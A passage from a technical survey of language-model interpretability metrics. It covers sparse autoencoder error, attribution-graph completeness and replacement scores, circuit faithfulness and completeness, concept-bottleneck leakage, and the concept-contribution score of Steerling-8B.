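Engels and colleagues think that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn than the linear part does. Their evidence comes partly from training a new SAE on each part of one SAE's remainder. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the linear part left 54%. The labels for the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points worse at predicting when a feature would be active. In addition, the length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the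 activation, as expected if that part is not a sum of a few ordinary features. All three differences support their view, but the first two are small and come from a single SAE's remainder. The nonlinear part also clearly has some structure that an SAE can learn, since the new SAE explained 41% of its variance.

When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear part. So the model's predictions depend on the nonlinear part too, even if SAEs are a poor tool for describing it. A more careful search for the best feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs on earlier parts of the network did somewhat better on the nonlinear part but could predict only 6%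 to 10% of the total error.

Later work has not settled what the nonlinear part is, and McDougall and colleagues still list the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem. The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan studied could in principle also distort the split. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after the 200th in each text, which should avoid most of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the extreme values are mainly on the first token.

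### Dictionaries for a single subject

If much of what a dictionary leaves unexplained consists of features it had no room for, a dictionary trained on a narrower subject should leave less unexplained. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on general text. Both sets were for layer 20 of Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity and also recovered more of the loss.

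The medical SAEs had more specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis and another for hair cells in the ear, while the general SAEs had features such as the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs were trained on medical text, so they should do better on it. The size of the improvement is still useful to know, because it came from the choice of training text and not from a larger dictionary.

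The researchers split the SAEs' remainder into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues had done. A linear map predicted less of the remainder for the medical SAEs than for the general ones, which fits the idea that the medical SAEs had learned features the general ones lacked. But the medical SAEs' nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's total variance, so the total remainder shrank only because the linear part shrank. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires.

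A specialized dictionary helps an investigator look for an unrecognized goal once they know which kind of text brings the goal out, but they may not know this.

### A certificate for the spliced model

All these losses are averages over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask what we can guarantee about new text from such a sample. Their certificate is an upper bound on the original model's expected loss, calculated using the spliced model. The idea is that the bound would be useless if the SAE had lost too much of what the model has learned.

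They first run the SAE on a separate set of texts and list the features that appear. On new texts they measure three quantities:

- A is the loss of the spliced model when it may use only the listed features.
- ε is the average absolute difference between the losses of the original model and the ordinary spliced model on the same sequence.
- η is the share of sequences that need a feature missing from the list.

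The bound is then

expected loss of the original model ≤ A + ε + Δη + sampling margin,

where Δ is the most that two models' losses on one sequence can differ. The margin shrinks as the sample grows. Because an ordinary loss has no upper limit, the researchers mix each prediction half and half with uniform guessing, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. (A bit is 0.69 nats.)

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, provided the model and the SAE stay fixed and the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the new text. In the experiments, the test sequences were 32-token pieces of English web text.

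For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences, the four terms are 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75, which gives a bound of about 7.9 bits. Uniform guessing would give 16.97 bits, and the researchers count any bound below that as informative. They acknowledge that testing the original model directly gives a much tighter bound of 5.5 bits, but that test doesn't evaluate the SAE. The bounds for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B were also informative, at 8.3 and 7.7 bits.

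Beating uniform guessing is a weak requirement. A is already roughly the original loss plus the gap that the SAE causes, and ε adds that gap again. With unlimited text and a complete list of features, the bound would therefore be the original loss plus twice the gap, assuming that splicing raises the loss on nearly every sequence. That bound is below uniform guessing whenever the SAE recovers more than 50% of the loss, with uniform guessing as the baseline, so the certificate is closely related to loss recovered.

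The results for Llama-3-8B show that a pass can mean little. The third column gives the loss recovered, calculated from the paper's losses, and the last column gives the certificate's limit for an unlimited sample. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits.

| Layer | Loss of spliced model (bits) | Loss recovered against uniform guessing | Same top token as original | Limit of the certificate (bits) |
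|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 11% | 1% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 41% | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 53% | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 71% | 36% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 78% | 47% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 67% | 7.2 |

Layers 4 to 16 cannot pass, however much text the researchers use. Layer 16 misses narrowly because about 5% of its sequences needed an unlisted feature. Layer 20 can pass, although the spliced model's most likely next token differs from the original's almost two thirds of the time. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, splicing at layer 20 cut accuracy from 80% to 64%. Even at layer 30, where accuracy was 76%, the two models' most likely tokens differed a third of the time. The certificate is therefore not enough reason to treat a spliced model as a substitute for the original.

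These figures may understate how well the Llama SAEs perform. To compare models on equal terms, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features active in each, but the Llama SAEs normally use 192. At layer 30, keeping more features active made the certificate easier to obtain.

They also examined why the early layers did so badly. After splicing, they compared the two models' predictions a few layers later, before the error had passed through the rest of the network. Errors from layers 4 and 8 were noticeable at once and grew quickly, while errors from layers 24 and later started small and hardly grew. Early layers thus seem to have both a larger reconstruction error and a larger L in the inequality that bounds fidelity error by L times reconstruction error. This pattern does not hold for every model, since the certificate hardly varied with depth in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues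 found good recovery in the first two layers, a sharp drop in layers 2 to 4, and gradual improvement after that.

A tighter bound would still apply only to average loss, which barely changes when the model behaves very differently on a few sequences. If splicing changed the loss by the maximum of 17 bits on one sequence in 10,000, the average would change by only 0.0017 bits.

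## Tracing one answer to features and to error terms

Ameisen and colleagues trace a model's answers one at a time, because an average over thousands of texts can't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Their attribution graphs show how strongly the tokens of a prompt influenced certain features, how strongly those features influenced others, and so on to the output. They can then calculate how much of the influence on the answer comes from features and how much comes from error nodes, which represent what the features leave unexplained.

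### Replacing every MLP at once

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, which covers a single layer, each feature reads the activation at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which they write at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The point of this design is that models often amplify the same piece of information in layer after layer. Separate transcoders need a new feature for each of these steps, while a cross-layer transcoder can cover them all with one.

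The researchers trained such dictionaries for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The small model's largest dictionary had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest dictionary had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

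The strictest test replaces every MLP with its reconstruction, leaves only the attention sublayers as they were, and runs the model, so errors can compound. With the largest dictionary, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were random short passages of the kind used in pretraining, limited to those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, on which the replacement would presumably do better. Because the test includes only correct predictions, it doesn't measure whether the replacement would repeat the original model's mistakes.

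### An output that matches by construction

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. So for each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalization steps. From then on, they hold these fixed.
2. They replace every MLP with its reconstruction from the cross-layer transcoder.
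3. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original, but it would do so with any dictionary, even one with no features, because the error nodes would then contain the whole output of every MLP. In the toy model, adding the remainder (0, 0, 1) to the reconstruction (12, 6, 1) brings the probability of "oui" back to 98% but doesn't explain how the model chose between yes and no.

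The error nodes are also constants calculated for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. To see how quickly the replacement diverges from the original model, they made the same small changes inside both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

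### Computing the two graph scores

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely answers. With attention and normalization fixed, each node's direct effect on a later one is linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains them.

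To measure indirect effects too, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the influence along single edges, A² the influence along paths of two edges, and so on. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. The logit's row in B gives every node's influence on the answer. If the graph includes several possible answers, the researchers average their rows, weighted by probability.

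*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definitions of the two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the tokens to the logits entirely through features.
- The graph completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the logits.

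In a simple example graph, the logit gets 0.9 of its input from a feature F and 0.1 from an error node. F gets half its input from a token and half from a second error node. The only path from the token to the logit goes through F, so the replacement score is the strength of that path, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other 0.55 comes from the error nodes, 0.10 of it directly and 0.45 through F.

For graph completeness, the logit has weight 1 and F has weight 0.9, its influence on the logit. The score is

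(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9) = 1.35 / 1.9 = 0.71.

The two scores can differ much more in a longer chain. If every node gets 10% of its input from error, graph completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.90 for a chain with one edge, 0.59 for five edges and 0.35 for ten.

Both scores use absolute values, which hide cancellation, so neither is a share of the logit itself. If two features contribute +10 and −9 to a logit and an error node contributes +1, the error node makes up half of the total of 2. But its share of the influence is only 1/20, because the absolute values add up to 20.

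### Scores on real prompts

The 18-layer model completes one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With the same number of features in separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer version also did better on average over 260 prompts.

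The difference in replacement scores may be mostly due to path length. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the logit had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If 80% of each node's input came from features or tokens, 60% of the influence along a path of 2.3 edges would be free of error. If the share were 78% and the path had 3.7 edges, 40% would be. This calculation is rough, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but the results are close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

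A shorter path is easier to follow but may not be the one the model took. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path through seven layers of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

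These scores also describe the full graph, which is far too large for anyone to read. To shrink it, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the most important edges between them. They can calculate the scores again with the removed nodes counted as error. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, the results were:

| Share of influence kept when removing nodes | Graph completeness score | Nodes left |
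|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The simple diagrams in the paper, with a dozen or so labeled boxes, contain even less. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognizes a math problem. Software limits can also shrink a graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

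A stricter version of the scores comes closer to measuring the labeled share. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the definitions from Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. Under these definitions, a feature counts as explained only if someone has put it into a group, though the group can still have the wrong label.

The scores also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that, in a test on 300 conversations, both scores rose as the conversations grew from two turns to six. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens' share of the influence may change. Nobody has yet found out which, so a higher score on a longer prompt is weak evidence of a better explanation.

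### Checking the graph against the model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so whether it also describes the original model has to be tested separately. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph, where 1 would mean that both rank all pairs of features in the same order.

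This is good evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter, though weaker than it may seem. The comparison leaves out whether an effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation does not test its size. The researchers also held attention fixed during their interventions, which makes direct effects between features almost certain to agree with the graph. Only indirect effects really test the graph, such as whether suppressing feature A weakens B and thereby C.

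Other experiments suggest that features capture only part of each mechanism. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its original strength.

### Why attention goes where it does

An attention sublayer consists of several heads. For each token position, a head calculates how much to draw on each earlier position (its attention pattern) and then copies information from those positions. Attribution graphs include the copied information but take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain how the head calculated it. This is their biggest omission, and it does not lower either score.

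For some prompts, this omits the main step of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B and not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. A graph could also miss a goal that worked by directing attention, even if it had no error nodes.

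The graphs also show only active features. Mentioning a well-known person in a question usually suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. The model can answer because these features are inactive, but inactive features do not appear in the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Four months after the original paper, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap in attention. Before a final normalization, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

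score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q is the activation at the position that receives information, x_k is the activation at the position that might supply it, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each activation is a sum of features, a constant and a remainder, so multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair. With two active features at each position, there are 16 terms. Four of them pair a feature with a feature, and seven involve a remainder. The researchers then list the largest terms.

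In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features for a correct answer, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

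Another example went against the researchers' expectations. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded if the color fit the fruit, and others responded if it did not. The model did not seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare. A graph with fixed attention could not have shown this, because in both cases the edges came from similar features on "banana", and the difference was in the heads carrying them.

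The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead. Each edge then crosses only one attention sublayer, but the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and explanations of them may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also decomposes the attention score for each position separately, although the final pattern depends on how large the scores are relative to one another. Researchers still have to look by hand for other positions whose scores strongly affect the pattern.

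Later work still leaves part of the computation unexplained. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that draws attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they still list attention and error nodes as limitations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calculates how much of an individual head's attention score comes from the identified features and how much remains unexplained.

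### Faithful circuits with missing parts

Older research on circuits avoids error nodes by building explanations from the model's own parts, such as attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed the definitions of faithfulness and completeness that most later work starts from. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

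They measured performance, F, as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The full model, M, scored 3.56. They then ablated every attention head outside their circuit, C, by replacing each head's output with its average output on similar sentences that mention three different people.

Circuit faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For their circuit of 26 heads the difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. (They left all the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task if all of those after the first layer are missing, so the heads don't achieve the 87% alone.)

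The circuit contained three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all three, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which normally did little of this copying, did it instead. Kamath and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had to intervene on many heads at once to change an answer.

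To detect missing backups, Wang and colleagues introduced a second criterion, circuit completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing about equally well:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

Niels and Iván, two participants in a training program for AI safety researchers, give an example. Node A does the first half of a task and node B₁ does the second, with B₂ as its backup. The circuit {A, B₁} scores 1, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But ablating B₁ in both lowers the circuit's score to 0.5, while the model still scores 1 because B₂ takes over. Adding B₂ to the circuit removes the difference.

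With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small differences. Then they built up subsets one head at a time, always choosing a head that made the difference larger. This produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's performance, so even a circuit that included the known backups failed the hardest version of the test. A simpler circuit, without the backups or the heads that lower the right name's score, was more faithful to the full model, with a difference of only 0.1, and would have been chosen on faithfulness alone.

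The completeness criterion also has problems. It compares the circuit with the model only after removing parts of the circuit, so it doesn't test whether adding a part would help. It includes faithfulness as the case where K, the set of removed parts, is empty. In another example by Niels and Iván, node A does the whole task, and two irrelevant nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit with A and the +1 node performs badly, so it counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete.

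Chen and colleagues explain why the usual search methods miss backup connections. Most methods start from a normal run of the model and disable one connection at a time. If either of two connections is enough (an OR gate), disabling one changes nothing, so the search may discard that connection. A search can instead start from a run on an altered prompt and restore connections one at a time. This reveals both connections in an OR gate but misses pairs in which both are necessary (an AND gate), because restoring only one has no effect.

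Their solution is to run both searches. In GPT-2 Small, the OR gates they found mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. Circuits found with both searches were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found the usual way. Removing them also damaged the model more, which is how this group measures completeness. The method still can't identify XOR gates, where the effect of one connection depends on the state of another.

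Backups are also a reason to distinguish graph completeness from circuit completeness. An attribution graph covers only what was active on one prompt. If a backup was inactive on that prompt, the graph can have a completeness score of 1 without including it, and a researcher who relied on the graph to disable a behavior might find that the behavior continued.

### How the ablation changes the score

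*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the score of this much-studied circuit varied with the ablation method. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of an average, and when heads were ablated at every token position instead of only where the circuit did not include them. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a much higher result than dividing the two averages.

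Scores also varied widely between sentences, with some reaching tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because very high and very low scores balance out, even if it matches the model on few individual sentences.

Some of this variation reflects a choice about what the circuit should explain. Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zeros removes both. Zeros therefore suit a researcher who wants the circuit to explain why the model produces a name at all, while averages suit one who only wants to explain which name it produces. The same paper demonstrates this in a tiny model built to calculate what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same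 for every input, so it belongs in the circuit if ablation means substituting zeros but not if it means substituting values from another input.

Small changes to the prompts can matter as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on a circuit for the same task in GPT-2, found with a fast approximate method and limited to 5% of the connections. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on sentences with two people and −0.62 on sentences with three.

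Faithfulness also has no upper limit, whereas the two graph scores always lie between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found a circuit of features in a small Pythia model with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning the circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. The score moved slowly and unevenly toward 1 as the researchers added features, so adding a correct piece to a circuit can make its score worse.

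## Models built to write their output as a sum over concepts

Researchers use attribution graphs and circuits to explain models that have already been trained. They can instead design a model that must compute its answers from concepts people have already labeled. Koh and colleagues named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the approach to attribute-based methods from 2009.

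A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). Unlike a decoder trained for the concept-completeness score, which may do computation that the model doesn't do, f is part of the model. Koh's group found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

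### Concept scores that carry more than their labels

The design ensures that the answer depends only on the concept scores, but those scores can carry information beyond what their labels describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose a bird classifier gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both scores indicate red wings, but f can learn to use the small difference to tell the species apart. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a classifier's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict the class "male".

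Leakage does not make a model less accurate, so it is easy to miss. One way to detect it is to predict the answer using only the model's scores for concepts that should be irrelevant. If those scores predict the answer better than the concepts' true values do, they must contain extra information.

Whether f can learn a hidden code also depends on the training method. Koh's group could train f on the true concept values, which prevents this, or train f and g jointly, which lets g add any information that helps f. They favored joint training. Margeloiu (2021) questioned that choice in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* after finding that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

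*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, training each one once. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. Inter-concept leakage is how much better one concept can be guessed from another using the model's predictions for both than using their true values.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
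|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, leaked almost twice as much as the ordinary design. This fits the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. The energy-based model has the lowest leakage in the table, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than its concepts, so low leakage is not evidence that the concepts explain the answers.

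Another drawback of a strict bottleneck is that the model can't use anything its concepts leave out. Many designs therefore add a side channel that carries other information from the input to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such channels as a direct route for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches the side channel off during training, so that the model learns to rely on it only when the concepts are not enough. Even then, correcting a concept by hand doesn't change the information in the side channel.

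### The case for building concepts in

In February 2026, the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't push a model to organize its activations into pieces that people can understand. A method that looks for such pieces after training may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Its results can also depend on chance, since SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features.

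Each concept's direction in Steerling-8B is a parameter that the model uses to compute its output. Guide Labs fixed the list of labeled concepts before training, so a second training run would use the same list. The paper calls a model inherently interpretable only with respect to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and does not claim that people can understand the whole network.

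The drawbacks of this design seem modest. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the share would shrink in a larger model with the same concepts. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

### Three terms for every logit

Steerling-8B has 32 layers, and the concept module comes after the last one. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

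h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions of 33,732 known concepts, which have labels, and u is a weighted sum of the directions of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is h − k − u.

To obtain the known concepts, Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million passages of text, grouped similar tags, and had the language model name each group. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text, and Steerling-8B learned to predict these marks. Almost all the concepts describe a text's topic. About 80 describe its tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern categories relevant to alignment. The list would therefore help little in describing an unfamiliar goal.

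The unknown concepts were trained to match the part of the activation that the known concepts left out. This makes them similar to the features of an SAE, except that the model was trained alongside them.

The model computes the logit of a token y by taking the inner product of h with a vector W_y that belongs to that token. Since h is a sum, the logit is one too:

logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

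This split is exact, but it would be just as exact with meaningless concepts, because the remainder contains whatever the concepts miss, as error nodes do in an attribution graph. Whether the concepts account for much of the output depends on training. Guide Labs encouraged this by applying dropout (random deletion) to the remainder at a rate of 10% during pretraining and 30% afterwards.

### Computing concept contribution

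Let K, U and E be the three terms of a logit, from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. The paper's score for how much of a prediction passes through the concept module is

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

averaged over predictions on text that the model did not see in training. During pretraining, it dipped slightly and then climbed from 0.62 to about 0.85. The table shows how it changed in later training, along with two other measures of the concepts' quality.

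| Stage | Concept contribution | Label alignment (1 to 5) | Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.851 | 3.73 | 1.907 |
| After mid-training | 0.876 | 3.77 | 1.546 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.893 | 3.81 | 2.863 |

Among models much smaller than Steerling-8B, those trained with more compute tended to have a higher concept contribution. The trend predicted a contribution of 0.915 for Steerling-8B, which reached 0.876 after mid-training.

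A designer can get a perfect score of 1.0 by leaving out the remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes such a design and reports that it performed almost as well as ordinary models. In a later experiment with a smaller model, leaving out the remainder hurt performance more. The loss was higher from the start of training and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible of four continuations, was about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%. Guide Labs kept the remainder for this reason.

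Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the remainder from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This result is better evidence than the score itself that the concept module supplies most of what the model needs for those tasks, but the deletion left both the known and the unknown concepts in place. The remainder may matter more while a model is learning than afterwards.

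### The labeled share

The numerator of concept contribution includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels. Suppose the absolute values of the three terms are 3 for the known concepts, 5 for the unknown ones and 1 for the remainder. Concept contribution is then (3 + 5)/9, or 0.89, but the labeled share is 3/9, or 0.33. If the known concepts contributed 0 and the unknown ones 8, concept contribution would still be 0.89.

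*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does not give a separate number for the known concepts in its text or tables, so the labeled share of Steerling-8B could be anything up to 0.876. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outsiders could calculate the exact share.

An experiment by Guide Labs shows that unknown concepts, which have no labels, can raise concept contribution by themselves. To save memory, the company restricts the directions of these concepts to a 256-dimensional space, although the activation has 4,096 dimensions. Removing this restriction in a smaller model raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to about 0.90, but the known concepts matched their labels no better and the model was no more capable.

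People can try to label the unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines which tokens each concept made more likely. One concept promoted British spellings, another promoted words for "you" in six languages, and a third promoted broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, the unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones, but a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful. This suggests that many of the unknown concepts could be labeled, which would raise the labeled share without changing the model. However, a list of promoted tokens shows only how a concept affects the output, not what activates it.

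### When the terms cancel

Like the graph scores, concept contribution uses absolute values, so it does not show whether any of a logit's three terms cancel each other. If the known concepts contribute +6, the unknown ones −6 and the remainder +1, the logit is 1. Concept contribution is 12/13, or 0.92, even though the two groups of concepts cancel and the logit equals the remainder.

Cancellation within a group has the opposite effect. The formula adds up the contributions of all the known concepts before taking the absolute value, so two known concepts that contribute +6 and −6 count as 0. The group then seems unimportant, even though removing either concept would change the logit by 6.

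Even without any cancellation, a model can score high when the concepts don't determine its answer. A model's choice between tokens depends on the differences between their logits, so a term that adds the same amount to every candidate has no effect on the choice. For the toy model's formal French question whose answer is yes, the dictionary's reconstruction, including the constants, adds 14 to the logits of both "oui" and "non". The remainder adds 2 to "oui" and subtracts 2 from "non". By the same formula, the concept contribution for "oui" is 14/16, or 0.875, as it is for the correct answer to each of the other questions. This is almost exactly Steerling-8B's score, yet the toy model's two features contain no information about whether the answer is yes or no.

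Splitting the difference between two logits into reconstruction and remainder would better test what decides the answer. Here the reconstruction would contribute 0 and the remainder 4.

### Whether the known concepts match their labels

For the label-alignment rating in the table, Guide Labs took a random sample of the known concepts and listed the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. A language model then rated how well those tokens matched the concept's label and description. A rating of 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit. The average of 3.77 is fairly good, but many labels could still be poor.

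The rating concerns the tokens a concept promotes, so it gives little information about when the concept is active. The release announcement measures that separately and reports an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that if one passage contains a concept and another does not, the model gives the first a higher score about 96% of the time. The reference labels are imperfect. They came from the smaller model that marked the training text, and when a language model rated that model's labels for relevance on another scale of 1 to 5, the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present".

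Neither test would necessarily catch leakage. In the paper's example, a concept labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The calculation of this concept's contribution would be correct, but the label would describe only part of that contribution.

Labels can also get worse with little effect on capability. Early in training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the reference labels before computing the output. In a smaller model, they compared continuing this replacement half the time with gradually phasing it out. Loss and benchmark results were about the same, but label alignment reached about 3.7 when the replacement continued and stalled near 2.6 when it was phased out. For Steerling-8B, they therefore continued the replacement throughout pretraining and phased it out only during mid-training.

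### High scores without clean separation or control

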